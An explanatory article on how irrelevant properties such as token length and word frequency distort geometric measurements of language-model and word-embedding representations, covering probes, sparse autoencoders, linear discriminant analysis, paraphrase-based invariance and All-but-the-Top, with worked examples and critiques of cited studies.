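# Nuisance Directions in the Geometry of Neural Network Representations

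## What is a nuisance direction, and how does it distort a geometric measurement?

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation, which is several thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model. An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, so researchers can study the model geometrically. They measure how far apart activations are, which ones point the same way, and whether a flat boundary separates one group from another. If such a boundary separates the activations of true sentences from those of false ones, researchers may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model represents truth in those activations.

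An activation encodes many properties of a token at once, and some are irrelevant to the question a researcher is asking, such as the token's number of letters, how common it is, or its position in the prompt. A nuisance direction is a direction in activation space that encodes an irrelevant property strongly enough to affect the measurement.

### The measurements

A direction is a unit vector $u$, and the component of an activation $h$ along it is the number $u \cdot h$. Much of the field works from the linear representation hypothesis. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes it this way: each feature of the input has its own direction, and an activation is roughly the sum of the few directions that apply, each multiplied by a strength. If so, a word's length and its meaning are added together in the same vector.

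Euclidean distance, $\|a-b\|$, is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine similarity, $\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$, depends on the vectors' directions but not their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Principal components are the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in decreasing order of variance. The first is the unit vector $u$ that maximises $u^\top \Sigma u$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the set.

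A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations through a score, $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples, then test the probe on other, held-out examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $\hat{h} = \sum_i f_i d_i + b$. Training minimises $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_0$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises the number of nonzero strengths $f_i$.

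Distances, cosines, principal components and SAEs do not distinguish directions by what they represent. A probe is trained on labels, but it will use any direction that predicts them.

### Irrelevant to what?

Whether a property is a nuisance depends on the question. *Visual Representations (2014)* points out that an image transformation that is a nuisance for one task may be informative for another. Word length is a nuisance to someone studying how a model relates countries to capitals, but it was central to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, in which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the current line already holds, which it does by adding up the lengths of the tokens. A linear probe on an early layer predicted this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The researchers then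 averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and deleted the main principal components of those averages. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Removing length beforehand as a nuisance would have removed the signal they were studying.

Their results also show that treating a property as a single direction can be a simplification. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and it takes six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal (2026)* describes a similar helix-like curve for the character count in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. A property like this occupies several directions, so deleting one leaves the others in place.

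Whether style is a nuisance also depends on the research question. *Sampling Reveals Style (2026)* studies formality and sarcasm and treats response length as a confound, a correlated property that could explain the result in place of the concept. For a researcher studying meaning, formality would itself be a nuisance.

Definitions also differ on whether a nuisance may be correlated with the thing of interest. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance $n$ as something that affects the data but shares no information with the label $y$, so that $I(y;n)=0$. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, requires only that the nuisance be distinct from the target, and allows the two to be correlated. In one set of biographies that Klein uses, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. Gender helps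 to predict occupation there, so it is not a nuisance under Achille and Soatto's definition, but a researcher measuring occupation would still want to keep it out of the measurement. Klein's looser definition suits language models better, because a surface property in real text is rarely independent of everything else.

### Hidden structure

A nuisance that has nothing to do with the concept does harm by adding variance. Take a space with only two axes. On the semantic axis, going from a country to its capital adds 3 units. On the length axis, each character adds 1 unit. Austria has seven letters and Vienna six, so the step from one to the other is $(3,-1)$. Switzerland has eleven letters and Bern four, which gives $(3,-7)$. The relation is identical in the two pairs, yet the cosine between the steps is

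$$\frac{3\cdot 3 + (-1)(-7)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{58}} = \frac{16}{24.1} \approx 0.66,$$

an angle of about 48 degrees. Drop the length axis and the cosine is 1. The Euclidean distance between the two steps falls from 6 to 0, which is the better evidence of the two, because with a single axis left a cosine can only be 1 or −1.

The four names come from Li and colleagues, who found that word length distorted this pattern in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They called such directions distractor features.

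The distortion depends on the size of the nuisance. If each character added only 0.1 units, the cosine would be 0.98 and the distortion would be easy to miss. At 1 unit per character, length dominates other measurements too. The semantic step is 3 in every capital pair and so has no variance, which makes the first principal component of these steps the length axis. Unrelated pairs can also look similar. The step from "strawberry" to "fig" is $(0,-7)$ in this space, and its cosine with the step from Switzerland to Bern is 0.92. A cosine search for pairs similar to Switzerland and Bern would therefore rank "strawberry" and "fig" above Austria and Vienna.

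*Meaning Contracts (2026)* reports that in real models, over a band of layers, the dominant high-variance directions hide an ordering by meaning in the activations. Removing those directions makes the ordering visible.

### False findings

A nuisance that is correlated with the concept can make a measurement appear to detect the concept when it may have detected only the nuisance. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell countries from capitals, using Austria, Switzerland, Germany and Portugal as the countries and Vienna, Bern, Berlin and Lisbon as the capitals. The rule "a name with more than six letters is a country" sorts all eight correctly. It would also sort Ukraine and Kyiv correctly if they were held out as test data, but it would class Cuba as a capital and Copenhagen as a country.

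A score can have good accuracy and still depend on a nuisance, as Klein shows in a short proof. Let the target $T$ and the nuisance $N$ each be 0 or 1, and compare two scores, $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Under $s_2$, every example with $T=1$ scores at least 1, and every example with $T=0$ scores at most $\alpha$, which is below 1. Both scores therefore rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUROC (the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one) of 1. However, if the nuisance changes while the target stays fixed, $s_2$ changes and $s_1$ does not.

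Klein then measured how far the scores of real probes move when only the nuisance changes. One task was to score the quality of service in restaurant reviews, with food quality as the nuisance. The two agreed 90% of the time in the training data. The test used reviews in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food, and Klein kept the 41% of these edits that two judge models accepted as clean. On activations from Qwen2.5-7B, the edits shifted the service scores of the probes that statistically tied for the best AUROC by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. On the biographies, changing the subject's gender shifted the scores of equally accurate occupation probes by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeon and nurse.

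Most of this dependence came from the training examples. Writing in the first person has no relation to sentiment in ordinary product reviews. When Klein sampled the training set so that the two were correlated, adding or removing a first-person reference shifted sentiment scores by a median of 12% to 17% of the gap between classes. With balanced training data, the net shift was small in three of the four settings.

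Probes trained on balanced data can still be sensitive to the nuisance, because the target and nuisance directions may overlap. Klein ran a noisy simulation with activations $x = Tu + Nv + \varepsilon$, where $u$ and $v$ are the target and nuisance directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Even with $T$ and $N$ uncorrelated in training, sensitivity to the nuisance rose by more than 0.8 of the class gap as $u$ and $v$ came closer together, while the AUROC of the standard probes changed by at most 0.03. On the restaurant reviews, where the service and food directions have a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, the overlap affected logistic probes much less.

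### Nuisance as whatever a paraphrase changes

All of these cases assume that the researcher can name the nuisance. Length is easy to name and count, but much of the surface variation between sentences is not. Recent work avoids this problem by using paraphrases, and treats any difference between the activations of two sentences with the same meaning as nuisance variation.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. They start from an anchor such as "What is the official language of France?" and collect rewordings of it ("Which language holds official status in France?") along with questions that mean something else ("What is the national currency of France?"). They record the activation of the last token of each sentence and subtract the anchor's. The differences from the rewordings give one matrix, $S_{\text{sp}}$ (for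 "semantic-preserving"), and the differences from the changed questions give another, $S_{\text{sc}}$ ("semantic-changing"). Each matrix is the average of $\Delta z\,\Delta z^\top$ over its differences $\Delta z$. Every direction $v$ then has a ratio,

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_{\text{sc}}\, v}{v^\top S_{\text{sp}}\, v},$$

which compares how far activations move along $v$ when the meaning changes with how far they move when only the wording does. Solving $S_{\text{sc}}v = \lambda S_{\text{sp}}v$ yields the directions in order of this ratio. The researchers keep the top few as the meaning part of the activation, and everything left over is the nuisance part.

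They tested this on nine models and 1,400 anchors. Only about 1% to 2% of the squared distance between the average activations of different topics fell in the nuisance part. They also swapped parts between activations and measured the change in next-token predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. As one would hope, taking the meaning part from a paraphrase changed Llama-3-8B's predictions less (0.040) than taking it from a question with a different meaning (0.360).

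Swapping the nuisance part gave less clear-cut results. The values were 0.138 with a paraphrase as the donor and 0.114 with a changed question, and the paraphrase was the more disruptive donor in all nine models. A likely reason is that a paraphrase recasts the whole sentence, while the currency question keeps most of the original structure. The nuisance part is not inert, and Dasgupta and colleagues accept that it probably still carries some meaning.

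The definition is broad. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) used eight families of paraphrase: formal, casual, question, technical, simplified, verbose, passive and imperative. Sentence length, register and grammar therefore all count as nuisances, even though someone studying style would want to keep formality. The same test also works on single SAE features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures how often a feature that is active on a sentence stays active on its paraphrases, and reports that rare features tend to drop out as dictionaries grow.

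The variation that the measurement leaves out depends on which paraphrases the researcher has. Dasgupta and colleagues fit each anchor's directions on ten rewordings, and ten differences can span at most ten of several thousand dimensions. The ratio's denominator is zero in all the others, so they add a small constant to keep it defined. A direction can therefore score well just because those ten rewordings did not vary along it. The scores also depend on which model writes the paraphrases. Ahtesham and Zhong divided a direction's squared response to a change of meaning by its average squared response to a paraphrase, so a score above 1 means the direction responds more strongly to meaning. Directions fitted on paraphrases written by Qwen2.5-7B kept only 31% to 68% of their score on paraphrases written by Mistral-7B, though their scores stayed above 1.

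Some changes of meaning also look like paraphrase on this measure. Ahtesham and Zhong report scores for six models, each with a single set of directions shared by all anchors. Adding or removing a negation scored between 1.69 and 4.82. Swapping one entity for another, such as a capacitor for a battery, scored between 0.49 and 0.68, so the directions chosen to track meaning responded less to the swap than to a rewording. Country and capital names are also entities. Their lengths pose a separate problem. A paraphrase of a sentence about Switzerland normally still contains the word "Switzerland", so the length of the name does not vary and the method cannot identify it as a nuisance.

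## How does token length hide word relations, and what does linear discriminant analysis change?

Li and colleagues came across the effect of word length while testing whether the directions in an SAE's dictionary form regular shapes. The classic example uses the words "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". If the same vector leads from each male word to its female counterpart, the four points form a parallelogram.

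### The search for parallelograms

Four vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ form a parallelogram when $b-a \approx d-c$. They form a trapezoid when the two differences are parallel, $b-a \propto d-c$, even if their lengths differ. Li and colleagues call both shapes crystals. They used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and mostly worked with dictionaries of about 16,000 directions.

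They computed the difference between every pair of directions, about 130 million pairs for a dictionary of that size, and clustered the differences. Pairs that share a relation also share a difference, so they should fall in the same cluster. Clustering the unscaled differences finds parallelograms. Scaling each difference to length 1 first finds trapezoids, because the clustering then ignores length.

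The search found mostly noise. Either the SAE directions do not encode relations as fixed steps, or some other property was hiding the steps. To find out which, Li and colleagues looked at layers 0 and 1, where many SAE features correspond to single words. They then used Gemma-2-2b's own activations, instead of SAE features, for pairs of words whose relation they already knew.

The pairs came from a dataset that Todd and colleagues built for *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). It has 197 countries with their capitals, 2,398 antonym pairs, 2,881 synonym pairs and about 5,000 pairs for each of three translation tasks. It also covers changes in word form. *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (2024) reuses the data and reports 293 verbs with their past tenses ("adapt", "adapted"), 205 nouns with their plurals ("wallet", "wallets") and 813 words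 with their capitalised forms ("plan", "Plan").

Even when the words had known relations, most sets of four were far from forming parallelograms or trapezoids, including Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern. Li and colleagues note that others had already found that man, woman, king and queen form an inaccurate parallelogram.

### Length in the first principal component

To see what was distorting the shapes, they computed the principal components of the differences between paired words in layer 0. They describe this layer as the token embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector before the network processes any context. Each pair's position along the first component was linearly related to the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. The direction along which the pairs differed most therefore mainly measured how many more characters one token had than the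 other.

Token length is so prominent partly because subtracting the vectors for Austria and Vienna cancels out whatever they share. As in the earlier example with two axes, the difference retains a change in meaning that hardly varies between pairs and a change in token length that varies a great deal.

It is not entirely clear from the plot what the component encodes. Li and colleagues refer to word length, but they measured the length of the last token, which equals word length only when the word is a single token. The two match for the antonyms and synonyms, where Todd and colleagues kept only single-token words, but a long place name can split into several tokens and end in a short one. Length also correlates with other properties, such as frequency. Common words tend to be short, so a component that tracks length will probably track frequency to some extent, and a plot against length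 alone cannot separate the two.

### Why a language model encodes length

A language model receives each token as an integer that doesn't indicate how many letters the token has. It can still learn token lengths during training if they help it predict text. They help with line breaking, which Gurnee and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even very small models can do this task. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that clustered the skills of a model with 70 million parameters, in which predicting these line breaks was one of the top 400 clusters.

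In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a line break. To do this, it needs the current line's length, the maximum width and the length of a word it has not yet written.

The calculation starts in the embedding. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embedding vectors of all tokens at each length from 1 to 14 characters. The first three principal components captured 70% of the variance among these averages. The averages form a circle along the first two components and oscillate along the third.

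Attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, then turn token lengths into a running count. Most of the early computation happens in five heads in the first layer. For the first $s$ tokens of a line, a head attends to the preceding line break, and its output corresponds to about $4s$ characters, because the average token has about four. Further into the line, it spreads its attention over as many as $r$ recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break, its output corresponds to about $4(s+r)$ characters. In both cases, the head adds a correction if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. The values of $s$ and $r$ differ between heads, so the sum of the heads' outputs is more precise than any single output. The five heads together predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first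 two layers reach 0.97.

Other heads compare the count with the line width. They rotate the count's curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes them attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the model uses several with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes such cases.

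Near its end, the network represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next token in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations, and it predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

In the "aluminum" prompt, they also directly replaced the model's count with other values in three early layers. Changing only a six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Inserting the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, also disrupted the prediction. Heads that normally attend to the last line break attended partly to "@@" instead.

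At least one model therefore uses token length in its computations, so training can favor embeddings that encode it. Gurnee and colleagues published diagrams of the same task for Gemma-2-2b, the model in Li and colleagues' study, but analyzed only Claude in detail. They also do not explain why length should be the largest source of variance among word pairs.

If Gemma's embedding also arranges token lengths in a circle, deleting the first principal component would remove only part of the differences in length.

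### How linear discriminant analysis works

Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) instead of trying to identify the length directions and delete them. LDA needs a label for every example. Here each example is the difference between two paired words, and its label is their relation, such as country and capital.

Suppose there are $C$ relations. Relation $c$ has $n_c$ differences $x_i$ with mean $\mu_c$, and the mean of all the differences is $\mu$. The within-class scatter matrix measures how far the differences lie from the mean of their own relation:

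$$S_W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sum_{i \in c} (x_i-\mu_c)(x_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

The between-class scatter matrix measures how far the relations' means lie from the overall mean:

$$S_B = \sum_{c=1}^{C} n_c\,(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top.$$

Along a direction $v$, every difference becomes one number, $v \cdot x_i$. The scatter of these numbers within relations is $v^\top S_W v$, and the scatter between relations is $v^\top S_B v$. A good direction has little of the first and a lot of the second, so LDA maximises the ratio

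$$J(v) = \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}.$$

The ratio that linear discriminant analysis maximizes has the same form as the one Dasgupta and colleagues used to separate meaning from wording, but it uses labelled relations instead of paraphrases.

Multiplying $v$ by a constant does not change $J$, so one can fix the denominator at 1 and maximise the numerator alone. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition, the function to maximise is

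$$v^\top S_B\, v - \lambda\,(v^\top S_W\, v - 1).$$

Setting its gradient to zero gives $S_B v = \lambda S_W v$. If $S_W$ has an inverse, this is an ordinary eigenvector problem:

$$S_W^{-1} S_B\, v = \lambda v.$$

Multiplying $S_B v = \lambda S_W v$ on the left by $v^\top$ shows that $\lambda = J(v)$. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, followed by the one with the second-largest, and so on. The vectors $\mu_c-\mu$, weighted by $n_c$, add up to zero, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. This means that at most $C-1$ eigenvalues can be above zero, so ten relations give at most nine useful directions.

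A small example shows how the method treats length. The space has one axis for meaning and one for length, as before, but the step in meaning now varies a little from pair to pair. There is also a second relation, antonyms, whose average step on the meaning axis is 0.

| Pair | Relation | Step in meaning | Change in length | Position along the LDA direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Vienna | capital | 3.5 | −1 | 3.52 |
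| Switzerland, Bern | capital | 2.5 | −7 | 2.63 |
| difficult, easy | antonym | 0.5 | −5 | 0.59 |
| hot, cold | antonym | −0.5 | +1 | −0.52 |

The scatter matrices are

$$S_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_B = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & -6 \\ -6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first principal component of these four steps lies almost entirely along the length axis and accounts for 82% of their variance. LDA instead finds the direction with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. This ratio is 9 on the meaning axis and $4/36 \approx 0.11$ on the length axis. It reaches its maximum of 9.11 along $(54,-1)$, which is very close to the meaning axis and clearly separates the two capital pairs from the two antonym pairs.

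The second axis gets a low ratio because its values vary widely within each relation and differ little between the two averages. The calculation doesn't use the fact that this axis represents length, so LDA also discards any other property with the same pattern, even one that nobody has interpreted. This is an advantage over deleting a known length direction, since researchers rarely have a full list of the nuisances.

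Whether LDA removes length depends on which relations the researcher includes. The best direction above still has a small length component, because the average change in length is −4 for the capitals and −2 for the antonyms. Three other relations in Todd and colleagues' dataset would make that component much larger. Capitalising a word adds no characters, a regular plural usually adds one, and a regular past tense usually adds two. The change in length therefore almost identifies which of the three relations a pair belongs to, and LDA on them could return length as one of the best directions.

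### What LDA changed in Gemma's activations

Li and colleagues compared projections onto principal components with projections onto LDA directions for layers 0 and 12 of Gemma-2-2b. With LDA, difference vectors for the same relation formed tighter clusters, and the country and capital names came much closer to forming a trapezoid. They concluded that distractor features can hide crystals already present in the activations.

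The numerical evidence is a silhouette score, which measures how well points fit the clusters that their labels assign them to. For each point $i$, let $p_i$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $q_i$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$s_i = \frac{q_i-p_i}{\max(p_i,\,q_i)},$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart, near 0 when they overlap, and negative when points tend to lie closer to another cluster than to their own. For the four pairs in the table it is −0.14 in the original two-dimensional space and 0.66 along the LDA direction.

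Li and colleagues plotted this score against the number of dimensions that LDA kept, for different layers. They found that LDA separates relations more easily in the middle of the network, at layer 12, where in their view the model begins to understand concepts. Some of the gap between layers may have a simpler cause. In the embedding, the vector for a word's last token has no information about the tokens before it. If a country's name takes three tokens, the last one may not be enough to identify the country, but by layer 12 repeated attention could have combined information from all three.

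A high silhouette score is weak evidence that LDA uncovered existing structure, because LDA chooses directions that make relations compact and far apart, which is also what the score measures. In the four-pair example, the score rises from −0.14 to 0.66 on the same pairs that were used to find the direction. Li and colleagues describe no test on held-out pairs and no baseline with shuffled relation labels. These checks matter because LDA can separate even arbitrary labels when it has enough dimensions.

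The paper does not state how many pairs it used, which matters for the same reason. Gemma-2-2b's activations have 2,304 dimensions. The capitals, past tenses, plurals and capitalised words in Todd and colleagues' dataset come to 1,508 pairs, too few for $S_W$ to have an inverse. Using only those pairs would require adjusting the method, for example by adding a small constant to the diagonal of $S_W$, and the result would depend on the adjustment. Including the translation pairs would give far more examples than dimensions.

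The same paper has better controls and stronger evidence for another claim than for the parallelogram claim, namely that SAE features active in the same passages have similar directions. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, counted which features were active together in blocks of 256 tokens, and grouped the features by these counts alone. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's group from its direction, and tested it on the rest. It beat classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. In a second test, they compared the groups with clusters based on cosine similarity, and the agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got with shuffled labels.

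It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing length. With ten relations, LDA would keep at most nine of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so it would discard length along with almost everything else in the activation. Either removing only length and measuring the shapes again or comparing pairs with the same change in length would isolate its contribution, but the paper reports neither test. The plot of the first principal component makes length a good candidate for the main distractor in layer 0, but it doesn't show the same for layer 12.

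The LDA result concerns activations, while the original question was about SAE directions, and the two differ somewhat in geometry. The variances of the SAE directions' principal components fall off roughly as a power law, a pattern Li and colleagues found to be much less pronounced in activations. LDA also cannot simply replace the original search, because it needs relation labels and an SAE's dictionary has none. The abstract still describes crystals as part of the structure of SAE features, but Li and colleagues made their conclusion more cautious. In 2024 they wrote that crystals "get revealed" when one removes the distractors, and in the 2025 journal version they wrote that crystals "may be revealed".

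### Word arithmetic without relation labels

A method that does not fit its directions to relation labels gives better evidence that other information obscures word relations. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) tested analogies in Meta's Llama-2-7b. It drew on earlier work that had found "concept" attention heads, which copy the meaning of a word from earlier text, and "token" heads, which copy its exact tokens.

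Each attention head has two weight matrices, $V$ and $O$, whose product determines what the head extracts from an activation and adds to the network's running total. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the top 80 concept heads:

$$L = \sum_{(l,h)} O_{(l,h)} V_{(l,h)},$$

where $l$ is the layer and $h$ the head. Multiplying an activation by $L$ gives the information that those heads would normally copy from it. The researchers built a second matrix from the top 80 token heads, and a third from all the heads as a baseline.

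The researchers put the same short phrase before every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" for places, to make the meaning clear. For each analogy, they computed a sum such as Athens − Greece + China and checked whether Beijing was the nearest of all the words in the task. With raw activations, the nearest word was correct 47% of the time. Multiplying the activations by the concept matrix raised accuracy to 80%. On capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as giving the model five examples and asking it to complete the analogy.

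The token matrix worked better for relations that involve spelling, such as "code" and "coding". Plurals of nouns worked with both matrices, which makes sense because a plural changes both the meaning and the spelling. The concept or token matrix beat the matrix of all heads on every task except adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, so the gain did not come just from passing activations through attention weights.

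Feucht and colleagues attribute the poor results with raw activations to "interference" from information unrelated to meaning, much as Li and colleagues blame distractor features. The evidence from Feucht and colleagues is stronger in one respect, because the improvement is hard to explain as a product of fitting the relations. The concept heads were already known to copy meanings, and no one adjusted their weights to bring the capital-city pairs together. The two studies share some data, because Feucht and colleagues took some of their word pairs from Todd and colleagues.

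The raw activations gave the right answer 47% of the time, well above chance, so the relations were partly visible despite the interference. Recovering them also didn't require as large a reduction in dimensions as LDA's. Llama-2-7b's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and accuracy held up when Feucht and colleagues reduced the matrix to its 256 strongest dimensions.

Their results do not show how much of the interference is due to length. The concept matrix suppresses whatever the concept heads do not copy, which may include spelling and capital letters as well as the number of characters.

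## How does word frequency shape the main directions, and what happens when they are removed?

Token length is correlated with word frequency, which is how often a word occurs in the training text. Researchers have known about the effect of frequency for much longer than the effect of token length. They first studied it in word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, usually of 300 numbers, based on the words that occur near it.

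### Why training makes frequency visible

*FRAGE* (2018) found that the vectors of common and rare words occupy different regions. More than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were other rare words, usually with unrelated meanings. If word vectors reflected only meaning, a rare word would lie close to common words with related meanings. The separation arises partly because training adjusts a word's vector when the word comes up in the text, so common words get many more adjustments. Their vectors moved about twice as far on average as those of rare words.

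Common and rare words also differ in meaning and grammar, which could explain some of the separation. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) avoided this problem by replacing occurrences of "the" with invented words of different frequencies, so that they all had the same kind of context. Their vectors still changed direction gradually as the words became rarer. In a second family of invented words, the rarest had vectors almost at right angles to one another, as random vectors would be, because the training data contained too few examples of them.

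Word frequency affects models differently. In the English version of BERT, an early language model from Google, common words lie near the origin and rare words far from it, but *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found the reverse in the multilingual version. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410m, a small open model, the vectors of common tokens stay within a tighter range during training than those of rare tokens.

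Language models also have a use for frequency. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final activation by the unembedding matrix $W$, which has one row per token, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function. When the context gives few clues, a sensible guess is to predict each token according to its overall frequency. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction is enough to do this. They looked for a vector $d$ such that

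$$\text{softmax}(Wd) \approx p_{\text{freq}},$$

where $p_{\text{freq}}$ is the distribution of token frequencies. This means that the dot product of $d$ with a token's row is roughly the logarithm of the token's frequency, plus a constant. A least-squares fit found such a vector in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. It was absent before training, and in Pythia the error of the fit fell by a factor of ten within a few hundred steps. In all the models, a gradient from rare to common tokens was visible in the first two principal components of the rows of $W$.

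An activation $y$ then splits into $\lambda d$ and a perpendicular remainder, and the predicted probability of a token $w$ becomes

$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(w)^{\lambda}\, L(w),$$

where $L(w)$ depends only on the remainder. At $\lambda = 0$ the frequency term disappears. On Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ started high and fell as the context accumulated, but it stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens.

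A frequency direction in the unembedding matrix is not necessarily prominent in the activations. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found such a direction in BERT's output layer, but its average absolute cosine with the activations just before that layer was only 0.08.

### All-but-the-Top

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed a simple way to remove the dominant directions from word vectors. They found that all the vectors in a vocabulary share a large mean $\mu$, between about a sixth and a half as long as the average vector. After they subtracted it, much of the remaining variance lay along roughly ten of the 300 dimensions.

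The mean alone can make unrelated words look similar. In word2vec, the mean vector has length 0.69, and the average length of a word vector is 2.04. If two word vectors of average length are at right angles to each other and to the mean once the mean is subtracted, their cosine before subtraction is $(0.69/2.04)^2 \approx 0.11$ instead of 0. For the skip-gram vectors that Mu and Viswanath trained themselves, the same calculation gives 0.29.

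Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from every word vector: $\tilde v(w) = v(w) - \mu$.
2. Compute the principal components $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ of the vectors $\tilde v(w)$.
3. Remove the top $D$ components:

$$v'(w) = \tilde v(w) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(u_i \cdot \tilde v(w)\big)\,u_i.$$

(The paper has $v(w)$ instead of $\tilde v(w)$ inside the sum, which leaves every word with the same component along each $u_i$.) As a rule of thumb, $D$ should be about $d/100$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Mu and Viswanath removed three components from word2vec and two from GloVe, both 300-dimensional.

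Denoising methods normally discard the weakest components. The justification for removing the strongest ones instead was a plot in which the position of words along the first two components visibly tracked their probability in text. Liu, Ungar and Sedoc (2018), in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation*, explain how this affects similarity scores. If two vectors of length 1 have components $\beta_i$ and $\beta'_i$ along the principal components, their cosine is $\sum_i \beta_i \beta'_i$. If the first component tracks frequency and two rare words both have a value of 0.5 on it, that component adds 0.25 to their cosine, whatever the words mean.

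In real embeddings, similarity scores depend on word frequency. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) drew random pairs of words from different frequency bands and found that the average cosine was highest between very common words in all three types of embedding it tested. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) argues that words of similar frequency get higher similarity scores than their meanings justify, although very common words might also be closer in meaning than other words.

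Mu and Viswanath tested their algorithm on several standard tasks, with scores out of 100:

| Test | word2vec before | word2vec after | GloVe before | GloVe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs (RG65) | 76.08 | 78.34 | 76.96 | 74.36 |
| Similarity of rare words (RW) | 53.74 | 54.33 | 46.41 | 52.04 |
| Sorting words into categories (battig) | 71.97 | 81.71 | 86.59 | 86.59 |
| Word analogies | 72.93 | 73.44 | 76.89 | 77.15 |
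| Similarity of sentences | 60.88 | 61.45 | 49.19 | 56.76 |

The similarity scores measure agreement with human ratings. They improved in 13 of the 14 comparisons on the seven word-similarity datasets. The exception was GloVe on RG65, although Mu and Viswanath describe the gains as consistent across all seven datasets. The gain of almost ten points on battig amounts to only about eight words, because the set has just 83.

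Performance on analogies improved little, probably because solving them involves subtracting vectors, which already cancels the mean and part of the dominant components. GloVe's larger gains on sentence tasks are consistent with its vectors being spread less evenly. Mu and Viswanath measured evenness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the vectors are spread equally in all directions. Removing the mean and dominant components raised GloVe's score from 0.065 to 0.6 and word2vec's from 0.7 to 0.95.

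They also used the processed vectors as input to text classifiers, and accuracy rose in 34 of 40 cases. However, they reported the best result for any $D$ from 0 to 4, which favours the processed vectors.

### Does high variance mean nuisance?

All-but-the-Top deletes the directions with the most variance, without measuring word frequency. The method is based on the assumption that these directions contain little that a user of the vectors needs.

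Later tests on word vectors gave mixed results. Kaneko and Bollegala (2020), in *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, applied All-but-the-Top to three sets of vectors and scored each on 11 benchmarks. The method raised 24 of the 33 scores, lowered seven and left two unchanged. All 11 scores for fastText vectors rose, but five of the 11 for word2vec fell, mostly by less than half a point. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) found that the variance of principal components is a poor predictor of how well vectors built from them perform.

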